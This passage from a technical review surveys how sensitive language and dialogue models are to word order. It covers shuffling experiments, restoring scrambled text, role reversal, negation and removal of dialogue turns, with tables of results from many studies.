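2. Cut the sentence in three, four or five places and consider ways to rearrange the pieces between the cuts.
3. Estimate how much each rearrangement would help. The cost of moving word $w_j$ to the place after $w_i$ is $-\log p(w_j \mid w_0 \dots w_i)$, its improbability after the words that currently come before that place.
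4. Calculate the full probability of 128 of the most promising orders, and adopt the best one if it beats the current order.
5. Stop when 128 rounds in a row have brought no improvement.

The method comes from the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The words are the cities, and an improbable transition from one word to the next corresponds to a long distance. In one example, ten successful steps turned a jumble beginning "the housed is 1967, period furniture" back into the original sentence, which described a restored building and its furniture.

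For short stretches, Whitammer and colleagues could check every possible order. They gave GPT-2 some ordinary text followed by seven tokens in unknown order, and calculated the probability of all 5,040 arrangements. The true order was the most probable one 83% of the time. (The texts came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's own training data, which may have made the task easier.) They then had the model predict the next token:

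| Order of the last seven tokens | Correct predictions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| True order | 38.1% | 30.1 |
| All orders, weighted by their probability | 36.3% | 35.1 |
| All orders, weighted equally | 14.3% | 177.1 |

Inferring the order recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, so the seven scrambled tokens contained nearly all the information that GPT-2 needed. But the last row shows that GPT-2 did not restore the order by itself when it received scrambled text. A separate calculation did this, using GPT-2 to estimate how probable each of the 5,040 arrangements was.

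The same was true of BERT, another gap-filling model, on GLUE. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT was 83.7% accurate with intact sentences, 65.5% with shuffled ones and 79.4% after IBIS had reordered the shuffled words. The exception was a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, where IBIS recovered only about two thirds of the score. This makes sense because a procedure that searches for the most probable order tends to correct the errors that BERT is supposed to detect.

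Whitammer and colleagues concluded that the words of a sentence can rarely form another sentence with substantially different information. Their results support this better for short sentences than for long ones. Three people compared 250 Wikipedia sentences with the versions that IBIS produced. For sentences under 20 words, they judged more than half of the pairs to have a similar or identical meaning, but the share dropped sharply for longer sentences. Even among the short sentences, nearly half of the pairs could have differed in meaning. Some mismatches may be failures of the search, but others are sensible sentences with a different meaning. In one example, an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin became an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered a thesis of Mao's.

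Restoration of this kind is biased towards more expected sentences. "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" and "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" contain the same words, so a procedure that picks the more probable order will always get one of them wrong. On newspaper text, the orders that IBIS found were on average slightly more probable than the originals, so even a perfect search for the most probable order would not always recover the original.

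Even so, the 2019 transformer probably ignored word order, which explains its result far better than restoring the order would. It had two layers and had learned English from 13,000 dialogues or fewer. GPT-2, with far more training, did much worse on scrambled text unless a search outside the model repaired the text. Pretraining also made He and colleagues' dialogue models more sensitive to shuffling, but it should have made them less sensitive if they were getting better at restoring order. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, plain averages of a small transformer's word vectors were more useful than its encoder's output. The question is much more open for large language models.

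### Asking the model for the original

Four tests can help to separate the two mechanisms in a large model. They lead to different predictions:

| Test | If the model ignores order | If the model restores order |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the original text | It often produces a wrong order | It produces the original |
| Shuffle over a distance too long to undo | The answer stays the same | The answer gets worse |
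| Compare the model's vectors for intact and scrambled text, layer by layer | They stay close throughout | They move apart, then closer again |
| Use words with two sensible orders | Both orders get the same reply | The scrambled words get the reply to the likelier order |

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) asked models to restore sentences in which the letters inside each word were scrambled but the words stayed in order. GPT-4 restored the opening of one sentence, "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The sentences came from news too recent for the models to have memorised. When every word was scrambled, GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits needed to recover the original by about 95%. Other leading models of the time did far worse.

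Cao and colleagues also had the models answer questions about scrambled text without asking them to restore it. They measured how much of the accuracy gain from intact text, compared with text made of random letters, remained after scrambling. GPT-4 kept 87.8% of that gain when every word was scrambled. It also did well on questions about dialogues, where its lead over the other models was wider than on questions about the news. Scrambling hurt its answers to arithmetic questions more than its other answers.

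To do this, GPT-4 must have recovered at least the important words in some form rather than ignoring the damage, because scrambling a word's letters changes its tokens and so removes the usual lexical cues. This was an early demonstration that a language model can restore damaged text internally, but only the letters within words were scrambled. The words themselves stayed in order, which made each one much easier to guess.

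Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested whether twelve models could restore the order of scrambled expressions. Because a scrambled sentence may have several correct solutions, they used 3,543 four-character fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. The models received every wrong order of each expression and had to give the original and a one-line explanation of its meaning.

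Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions, while people restored 46.5% to 88.6%, depending on the script. Yet the models' explanations were often plausible. The characters of one Chinese expression mean "topple", "state", "topple" and "city", and together they describe a woman of extraordinary beauty. Given the scrambled characters, DeepSeek-V3 explained the correct meaning, while the smaller Qwen-3-8B gave the literal one, a country and its cities falling to an enemy. A model can give either explanation without finding the right order. The models did worst in Korean, restoring an average of 5.7%, compared with 25.2% in simplified Chinese. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the writing system, since a Korean syllable block suggests less about the meaning than a Chinese character does.

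A failed restoration does not prove that the model had no access to the order. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 for one line of reasoning before its answer raised its restoration rate from 20.1% to 62.2%, so it could often work out the order but did not when it had to answer at once. The same instruction lowered Qwen-3-8B's rate from 15.8% to 12.6%. None of the twelve models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may do much better. Success would prove only that a model can restore the text when asked. The model might still base its reply to a scrambled conversation on a few familiar words.

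### Shuffles too wide to undo

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* scrambled the words of an entire chain of thought, which can run to hundreds or thousands of words, too many for any reader to put back in order. If a model remains accurate after such a shuffle, it is not plausible that it does so by restoring the original order.

The experiment also included a milder shuffle that kept each word in its own line, and a second task, CodeElo, in which the model must write a program that passes a set of tests. The table gives accuracy on both tasks. The models had to answer immediately after reading the reasoning, so they could not solve the problem from scratch.

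| Task | Model | Intact | Shuffled within lines | Shuffled across the chain | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 72.0% | 77.7% | 0.0% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 90.6% | 62.2% | 4.0% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| CodeElo | OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3% | 36.0% | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5% | 65.7% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

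On the mathematics problems, two of the three models did as well when the words of the reasoning were shuffled as when the reasoning was intact. But shuffling leaves the answer in the text (it occurs seven times in the paper's sample chain), so these models may only have had to find it.

Hiding the answer lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3% when the reasoning was intact, and from 90.9% to 71.3% when whole lines were shuffled. The experiment did not combine a hidden answer with shuffled words, so we don't know how much of the 62% to 90% depended on the answer being there. The models were not simply choosing the most frequent candidate, because GPT-OSS's accuracy on word-shuffled chains was slightly higher, at 64.9%, when the text also contained a false answer three times as often as the true one.

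The control with random words is also inconclusive. The paper describes these words as samples from the word frequencies "of the reasoning chain". If they came from the chain for the same problem, they would nearly always include the answer, and a model that ignored order should have done almost as well as on the shuffled chain. But accuracy was close to zero, so the frequencies may have come from many chains together. In that case, the control removed the answer along with everything else specific to the problem.

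Writing a program is different because the model cannot answer by copying a single number. Shuffling the whole chain lowered every model's score on this task by at least 19 points. DeepSeek lost nothing when the words moved only within their lines, but 36 points when they moved across the whole chain. A model that could restore the word order of short lines but not of long texts would produce this pattern. So would a model that treated each line as a bag of words and relied on the order of the lines, so the result at most suggests that DeepSeek restores word order. OLMo's score fell sharply under both shuffles, so tolerance of scrambled text differs between models as well as between tasks.

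### Comparing layers

The scores so far measure a model's output. Researchers can also look for restoration inside the model by giving it an intact sentence and a scrambled version, then measuring the distance between the two internal vectors at each layer. If the model ignores order, the distance should stay small at every layer. If it restores the sentence, the distance should shrink again at a later layer. If it uses order but cannot restore it, the distance should keep growing.

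The nearest evidence is in Wu and Khosla (2026), *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They studied 16 language models, from early gap-filling models to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each model, they calculated the distances between the vectors of different sentences, then correlated these distances between pairs of models. A high correlation means that the two models treat the same sentences as similar.

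In the second-to-last layer, the average correlation was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead. It was 0.22 when that model received the original words in scrambled order, and 0.21 when it received only the content words in shuffled order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases, which contain different words. Through the middle layers, the gap with intact sentences narrowed for paraphrases and widened for scrambled sentences.

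The early layers seem to represent mostly which words are present, and the middle layers seem to combine them in ways that depend on order. Neither ignoring word order nor fully restoring it fits the results well. If the models treated sentences as bags of words, scrambling would have done little damage at any layer, and if they reliably rebuilt the sentences, the scrambled versions should have ended up near the intact ones, as the paraphrases did. Some changes in order mattered less than others, since swapping who did what to whom barely lowered the correlation.

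The experiment always compares one model with another, so it does not measure how far a scrambled sentence is from its original within a single model. Wu and Khosla also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, which may hide restoration that affects only the few tokens a reply depends on. Unfamiliar input may also explain part of the decline. A more direct test would apply the same layer-by-layer measurement within one chat model, using the last token before the reply instead of an average.

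### Sentences with two sensible orders

The cat and the mouse allow a test that needs no access to the network's internals. Choose two replies that fit different orders of the same words. "Did the mouse get away?" fits the cat chasing the mouse, and "What a brave mouse!" fits the reverse. For any version $x$ of the sentence, calculate how strongly the model prefers the first of these replies:

$$D(x) = \log P(\text{Did the mouse get away?} \mid x) - \log P(\text{What a brave mouse!} \mid x)$$

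We can then compare $D$ for a sentence in which the cat chases the mouse, one in which the mouse chases the cat, and several random shuffles of the words. If the model ignores order, all the values should be about equal. If it restores order, $D$ should differ between the two intact sentences, and the shuffles should give values close to that of the first sentence, because cats usually chase mice. If $D$ differs between the intact sentences but the shuffles give a value somewhere in between, the model uses word order but does not clearly restore a particular order when the words are shuffled.

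A model may prefer one reply for its wording alone, so comparing two replies once would not be enough. Comparing the same two replies across all versions of the sentence removes most of this problem. The test also needs sentences that differ in how much likelier one order is than the other. In "The waiter thanked the guest", the two orders are about equally likely, so a model that restores order cannot reliably recover the original. Its preference between the replies should vary from one shuffle to the next or stay weak. With the cat and the mouse, it should clearly prefer one reply. A model that ignores order would respond the same way to both intact versions of either sentence.

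## Edits that ought to change the reply

If somebody says that the mouse chased the cat, a model that replies "Did the mouse get away?" has missed the meaning of the sentence. If the message reads "chased mouse the cat the", the same reply is a reasonable guess that a person might make too. Such tolerance can be useful, because people get words in the wrong order when they type quickly or speak a foreign language. So insensitivity to word order can be a strength or a fault, depending on whether the edit changed the meaning.

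Niu and Bansal designed their 2018 experiments around this difference. They call a model over-sensitive if its output changes even though the meaning of the input has not, and over-stable if its output stays the same even though the meaning has changed.

### Harmless edits and changes of meaning in dialogue

Their main test used the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, 1 million conversations in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. They tested VHRED, a recurrent encoder-decoder with attention, and Reranking-RL, whose training discouraged dull replies that would fit almost any conversation. Five of their edits should leave the reply as it was, and two should change it.

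The table gives the F1 score for technical actions and the embedding similarity between a model's replies before and after each edit (1 means no difference). An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the intact history.

| Edit | Should the reply change? | F1, VHRED | F1, Reranking-RL | Reply similarity, VHRED | Reply similarity, Reranking-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.94 | 5.67 | | |
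| Neighbouring words swapped ("I don't want to you go") | No | 6.10* | 5.49* | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Function words deleted ("Ben ate carrot") | No | 5.49* | 5.51* | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Words paraphrased ("purchased a bicycle") | No | 5.38* | 5.28* | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sentences paraphrased by a neural network | No | 4.25* | 4.47* | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Grammar errors ("He don't like cake") | No | 5.60* | 5.33* | 0.58 | 0.74 |
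| Negation added ("I don't want some coffee") | Yes | 6.06 | 5.61 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Antonyms ("You need to uninstall Ubuntu") | Yes | 5.85 | 5.68 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

These results are nearly the reverse of what one would want. Every harmless edit significantly changed both models' scores (though swapping words raised VHRED's slightly), while negation and antonyms made no significant difference to either model.

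Niu and Bansal concluded that both models were ignoring the changes of meaning. The similarity scores suggest something a little different. Negation changed VHRED's replies about as much as swapping words did, so the model did react to it, but no more than to a typing error. It reacted far more to a paraphrase. The number of original words that survive seems to matter more than the meaning: a swap keeps all of them, negation and antonyms affect about one per turn, and a paraphrase can replace most of them. (The paraphrases were not perfect. People gave them an average of 3.26 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, so some of the changed replies may have been justified.)

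The steady F1 is also only weak evidence of over-stability. A good reply to a user who does *not* want to install a program may still mention installing it, so a model that understood the negation could keep its score. And because Niu and Bansal negated the first verb in every turn, some of the edited conversations may have had no sensible continuation. They acknowledge that these histories may not correspond to any task, and ask only for a different reply from before, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that." The similarity scores show that the models often met that standard.

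Edits can also damage individual replies in ways that an average doesn't show. In one conversation, a user asked how to recover some disk space. Given the intact history, VHRED suggested using the Live CD and installing Ubuntu on the Windows partition. After a few word swaps, which produced phrases such as "you could your save ubuntu and files", it replied only "I am using ubuntu."

The original models' trouble with grammar errors came more from their vocabulary than from the grammar, because they treated a familiar word with a wrong ending as a different word. When Niu and Bansal split rare words into smaller pieces, so that "cakes" became "cake" and "s", the errors no longer lowered VHRED's F1 significantly (5.99 to 5.86).

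### Training a model to abandon the old reply

Niu and Bansal then tried to correct both faults by further training. For the harmless edits, they paired each edited history with the original human reply and trained the model to predict it as usual. For negation and antonyms, this would teach exactly the wrong lesson, because the original reply should no longer fit. They therefore added a max-margin term to the loss:

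$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; M + \log P(t_i \mid a_i) - \log P(t_i \mid s_i)\bigr)$$

Here $t_i$ is the human reply, $s_i$ the intact history and $a_i$ the edited one. They set the weight $\alpha$ to 1 and the margin $M$ to 0.1. The added penalty is zero when the reply's log-probability is at least 0.1 higher with the intact history than with the edited one, which means the reply is at least about 10% more probable. If the log-probability is -30 with the intact history and -30.02 with the edited one, the edit has made the reply only slightly less probable, and the penalty is 0.1 - 0.02 = 0.08.

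| Model and edit | F1 on edited histories, before | F1 on edited histories, after | F1 on intact histories, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED, negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| VHRED, antonyms | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |
| Reranking-RL, negation | 5.61 | 4.92 | 6.10 |
| Reranking-RL, antonyms | 5.68 | 5.30 | 5.80 |

All the scores on edited histories fell significantly, as intended. The scores on intact histories did not get worse, and Reranking-RL's improved significantly. Crowdworkers preferred the replies of the VHRED model trained on antonyms to those of the original model (40% against 31%, the rest being ties), but not those of the model trained on negation (34% against 41%).

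A lower F1 means that the model's reply is less like the old one, but the new reply may still be unsuitable. The loss provides no example of a good answer to "I don't want some coffee". Because the edit put a negation into every turn, a model could also satisfy the loss simply by learning that many negations together make the usual reply less likely, without working out what any of them applied to.

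Training on harmless edits gave clearer benefits. VHRED's F1 on intact histories rose from 5.94 to 6.42 when the training data included swapped words, and to 6.74 when it included all five harmless edits. Crowdworkers preferred this last model's replies 49% to 28%.

### Two bots that needed only the names

None of the edits that worked on the Ubuntu models had any effect on DynoNet, a model for the MutualFriends task, in which two bots look for the friend they have in common. DynoNet stores a bot's list of friends as a graph of entities, such as schools and employers, and updates the graph during the conversation.

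Niu and Bansal therefore made more drastic edits. Completely random messages lowered the completion rate only from 94% to 82%, because the bots could also guess by selecting friends. When they randomized the words but kept the entities in place, the rate was 95% and the bots took 17.2 turns on average instead of 16.1, so everything in the messages apart from the entities saved about one turn.

The entities clearly mattered. When Niu and Bansal replaced them with misleading ones from the other bot's list, completion fell to 77%, lower than with no usable words. Similarly, Sankar and colleagues found on the same dataset a year later that deleting nouns hurt their transformer's predictions about 20 times as much as shuffling words did.

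DynoNet's success with random words is the clearest case of reliance on lexical cues in these dialogue experiments, but it is partly a result of the design, since the graph was built to track entities. This reliance is hard to call a fault when the bots succeed. It would be a fault in a conversation where "none of my friends work there" and "all of my friends work there" call for different moves, but evidently such cases rarely decided the outcome.

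### Whether a shuffled sentence has a correct label

With single sentences, one can often say exactly what the right answer is. *UnNatural Language Inference* tested entailment classifiers, which label a pair of sentences (a premise and a hypothesis) as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It shuffled each pair in 100 ways, leaving no word in its original position.

The paper calls its scores permutation acceptance. Let $a_i$ be the share of pair $i$'s shuffles for which the model gives the label that was correct for the intact pair. For $N$ pairs and a threshold $x$,

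$$\Omega_x = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{i : a_i > x\}\bigr|$$

is the share of pairs that exceed the threshold. $\Omega_{\text{max}}$ requires only one accepted shuffle, and $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ requires more than a third, which is the rate expected from guessing. Two further scores average $a_i$ itself: $\mathcal{P}^c$ over the pairs that the model labelled correctly when they were intact, and $\mathcal{P}^f$ over the pairs that it got wrong when intact but right for at least one shuffle.

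Suppose there are four pairs with ten shuffles each, and the model gives the correct label to 9, 5, 2 and 0 of the shuffles. Three pairs have at least one correctly labeled shuffle, so $\Omega_{\text{max}}$ is 75%. Two pairs have more than a third of their shuffles labeled correctly, so $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ is 50%. If the model was right about the intact versions of only the pairs with 9 and 2, then $\mathcal{P}^c$ is the average of 90% and 20%, or 55%. $\mathcal{P}^f$ is 50%, from the pair with 5 alone, because the pair with 0 doesn't count.

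RoBERTa, the gap-filling model, labelled 90.6% of intact pairs correctly on the standard dataset MNLI. Its $\Omega_{\text{max}}$ was 98.7%. This is the paper's most striking figure but its least informative, because a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts and so would also score close to 100%. A random guesser would score only about 50% on $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$, where RoBERTa scored 79.4%. The most useful score is probably $\mathcal{P}^c$, which would be 33% for a guesser and 100% for a bag-of-words model. RoBERTa scored 70.7%. Its predictions were also very confident, which is evidence against guessing.

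The recurrent network in the study had a $\mathcal{P}^c$ of 80.0%, so it was less sensitive to word order than the large pretrained transformer. In the 2019 dialogue experiment, recurrent networks were more sensitive to word order than the transformers, which were small and had no pretraining.

*UnNatural Language Inference* treats acceptance of shuffled sentences as a failure. It adopts the view that understanding a sentence means knowing the conditions under which it would be true. On this view, a scrambled string of words has no such conditions, so nothing can follow from it or contradict it. A model consistent with this view would always answer "neutral" or, if it failed to interpret the words, spread its answers evenly over the three labels.

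The words in a shuffled premise and hypothesis can still be good evidence about the original pair. One premise states that some people "weren't operating at the level of metaphor", and its hypothesis states that they were. After shuffling, the two sentences still contain nearly the same words, and only one contains "n't", so "contradiction" is a sensible guess. A model that must choose one of three labels would lose accuracy by not using this evidence.

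The paper's own test with people gives this objection some support. Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs with 58% and 38% accuracy, so one could often recover the label, while the other did little better than chance. The researchers point out that both did much worse than RoBERTa, but the sample included only shuffles that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so its accuracy was 100% by construction. On the pairs that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly in their original order, the better expert scored 65%, not far from RoBERTa's average of 71% over all shuffles of such pairs.

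The transformers may also have accepted some shuffles by partly restoring the original order, since they accepted shuffles more often when words had their usual kinds of neighbours. For these reasons, a label that stays the same after a shuffle does not prove much. Edits that produce a well-formed sentence with a different meaning would be a better test.

### Swapping two nouns

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, included such an edit. They fine-tuned BERT and two related models on tasks from GLUE, kept only the examples that each model got right, and balanced the two possible labels, so that accuracy was 100% on intact text and guessing would give 50%. Then they shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Their word-order sensitivity score is

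$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - 50}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling. It is 0 if shuffling makes no difference and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing. In a separate test, they swapped two random nouns.

| Task | Accuracy, words shuffled | Sensitivity | Accuracy, two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 0.99 | 71.8% |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.9% |
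| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 83.2% | 0.34 | 86.9% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 0.32 | 97.8% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 0.21 | 94.3% |

In these accuracies, the original label always counts as correct. That is usually fair for film reviews, since swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism, but it often isn't for questions. One model correctly judged that a passage answered "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" and was 99% confident that it also answered "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" This is over-stability, because the edited question is grammatical and has a different meaning.

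Pham and colleagues also found that, in a RoBERTa model trained on the question task, 15 of the 144 attention heads linked similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. About half of the model's advantage over guessing therefore depended on these word-matching heads.

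The same kind of model was almost perfectly sensitive to word order when judging grammar. Networks of this type can evidently use word order, but most of the other tasks they were fine-tuned on hardly required it.

Shuffling has an even larger effect when the test demands an exact word. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word in each sentence and had two multilingual gap-filling models, mBERT and XLM-R, predict it without fine-tuning. In English, XLM-R's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 0.6% when they shuffled all the words. Neither model got more than 2.5% right after this shuffling in any of the five main languages, even in Russian, where word endings show much of what English expresses by order.

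This collapse does not mean that the models grasp sentence structure. The gap moved along with the other words, so the models had to guess a missing word at a place where it didn't belong. Feldman and colleagues note that their shuffles destroy word order and well-formedness together. The comparison with GLUE mainly shows how much the effect of shuffling depends on what the model has to output. A few keywords can be enough to choose between two labels, but they rarely determine the exact missing word. A dialogue model's reply lies somewhere in between, since many different replies may suit the same topic.

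### When only the order shows who did what

The words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" suggest who chopped what, whatever order they appear in. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, argue that because word order is often redundant in this way, models can represent it and still seem insensitive to it. In most sentences the words alone suggest who did what, so averages over ordinary text conceal how models handle the sentences where order determines the meaning.

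They trained a small classifier for each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to tell from a noun's internal vector whether it was the subject or the object of its verb. Then they divided the test nouns by whether their role was the one you would expect from the word alone. The classifiers were accurate from the first layer on for nouns in expected roles, but only after the middle layers for nouns in unexpected roles, once the vectors had absorbed enough information from the rest of the sentence.

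This could still have been an effect of which other words were present. The researchers therefore swapped subjects and objects to make pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". A bag of words cannot distinguish these, but classifiers on the higher layers mostly got both right. They also scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Classifiers trained on the scrambled text did little better than chance on the unexpected roles, so a word's rough position was not enough to identify its role.

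The two models thus build a representation of grammatical role from exact word order that can override the lexical cues. This is consistent with the Apollo and Phillips example, because a model may contain information that its final answer doesn't use. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found a similar gap in four language models. Some attention heads reliably captured who did what to whom. But the overall similarity of two sentences' representations reflected their syntax and not whether the roles were the same, whereas people's judgements of similarity did depend on the roles.

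Average perplexity in dialogue could likewise hide the few conversations in which a model depends on order.

### Role reversal in chat models

Chat models can answer direct questions about reversed roles. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", joined to two unrelated clauses, and asked, "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" A model that relied on the words and ignored their order would answer yes. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini answered correctly nearly every time.

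Emura and Sugawara selected models that were at least 70% accurate on such implausible sentences, so the experiment cannot show how common failures are. They also excluded every sentence pattern on which a model scored below 80%. This removed two patterns for all seven models, both with two objects in a row, as in "sent the gift the friend". The human participants also had trouble with these two patterns.

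The main experiment made the task harder by inserting sums between the words ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender"), which the models had to solve while reading. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini lost more accuracy on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 already did worse on implausible sentences when the sums were present but could be ignored. People also lost more accuracy on implausible sentences (from 92% to 75%) than on plausible ones (from 95% to 82%) when they had to do the sums, though only 14 participants remained after screening.

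These models can use word order to override a strong lexical expectation, but they fall back on that expectation when the text is cluttered or the task is demanding. A real conversation may be closer to the second situation. The models were asked directly about the roles, whereas someone chatting about a bartender seldom checks whether the listener noticed who did the blending. There seems to be no published role-reversal test in which a current chat model simply continues a conversation.

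### Negation in chat models

Current models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six benchmarks and added a negation, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The range across all eight models was 37% to 71%.

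Some of these repetitions may be excusable. Few people ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a model that treated the "not" as a mistake would be helpful to answer "Madrid". But the models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, which is odd, because knowing the capital for certain should make it easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the way four open models process negation. Adding "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a particular alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the model still gives it.

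Information about negation, like information about grammatical roles, can be present in a model without determining its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both contain components that process negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers switched that attention off.

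Models can also be over-sensitive to how a negation is worded. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix, such as "un-", or with the word "not".

Negation tests give less direct evidence about word order than role reversals do. Adding "not" changes the bag of words, so a model without any grammar could learn to react to it, and a model that fails has missed a word rather than a change in order. A test of both negation and word order would compare "I want tea, not coffee" with "I want coffee, not tea", which use the same words in a different order to request different drinks.

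### New orders with the same meaning

Sensitivity to word order is a fault when a change in order leaves the meaning the same. Current models seem to handle such changes fairly well in English. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks, rephrased either by replacing words with synonyms or by changing the sentence structure, such as from active to passive. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, changing the structure lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and using synonyms lowered it by 7.7.

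Kostić and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammar. But the synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. In one of their examples, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of his theory. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a given passage and the answer was left unchanged, the gap was much smaller (3.4 points against 2.7).

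The losses were larger in Hindi and Malayalam, which allow much freer word order than English. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,319 arithmetic word problems in both languages. They divided each sentence into groups of words that belong together, such as a noun with its adjectives, and rearranged the groups at random without moving any across punctuation or important conjunctions. The table shows accuracy in Hindi when the models reasoned step by step without worked examples.

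| Model | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% | 25.4% |

Changing active sentences to passive and vice versa cost GPT-OSS-20B about as much, 10.2 points.

Part of these losses may be legitimate, because some problems may have become ambiguous when reordered. Nhayakkat and colleagues used Gemini models to do the grouping and to judge whether the new questions were still clear. They checked the meaning with sentence embeddings, which gave high scores even to completely random orders (87% to 93% similarity in Hindi). Testing Hindi and Malayalam speakers on the same questions would show how many problems became ambiguous.

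The effect of reordering also depended on the task. It lowered Gemma-2-27B's score by only 2 to 4 points on multiple-choice science questions in Hindi, compared with about 10 on arithmetic. Key terms are often enough to answer a science question, but solving an arithmetic problem requires knowing who has how many of what. The most common error on the reordered problems was attaching a quantity to the wrong person or thing. The researchers also took problems that Gemma-2-9B had got wrong only in the new order and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the original order. Replacing the vectors at words that link things to their quantities was the most effective way to restore the right answer.

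In both languages, word endings and particles carry much of the information about who did what, and the reordering left them attached to their nouns, so a reader who relied on them would lose little. The models seem to have used the usual word order as a cue to the structure of these sentences, and failed to track the quantities without it. Their sensitivity to order was therefore not a sign that they had understood that structure.

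## Order and removal of whole turns

Moving or deleting whole turns leaves the remaining sentences intact, so scrambled sentences can't explain a change in the reply. These tests can show which parts of a conversation a reply depends on, but judging whether it should depend on them also requires knowing which turns a person would have used.

### Removing the turns that led to a reply

Feng and colleagues gathered this information for 160 dialogues, half from ESConv, in which one person supports another through a difficult time, and half from MSC, a collection of long casual chats. Eight annotators marked the turns, or parts of turns, that directly led to each reply, and an expert corrected their work. In one ESConv dialogue, somebody says that studying online during the pandemic has become too much, and three turns later the supporter asks, "How long are you doing the online school?" The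 complaint counts as the cause of this question because no other turn mentions online learning. At the same point, BlenderBot produced a farewell and good wishes for the future.

The researchers fine-tuned BlenderBot and DialoGPT on these datasets, then removed either the causes or the other turns from the test histories. The table gives the perplexity of the human reply and, in brackets, the BLEU score between the model's replies before and after the removal (1 means identical).

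| Dataset | Model | Intact | Without the causes | Without all other turns | Without an equal number of other turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | BlenderBot | 12.16 | 12.35 (0.86) | 22.65 (0.15) | 13.13 (0.48) |
| | DialoGPT | 400.15 | 452.91 (0.81) | 474.42 (0.11) | 469.51 (0.35) |
| MSC | BlenderBot | 48.29 | 48.82 (0.95) | 58.53 (0.09) | 49.69 (0.39) |
| | DialoGPT | 404.08 | 480.95 (0.82) | 590.28 (0.37) | 575.12 (0.48) |

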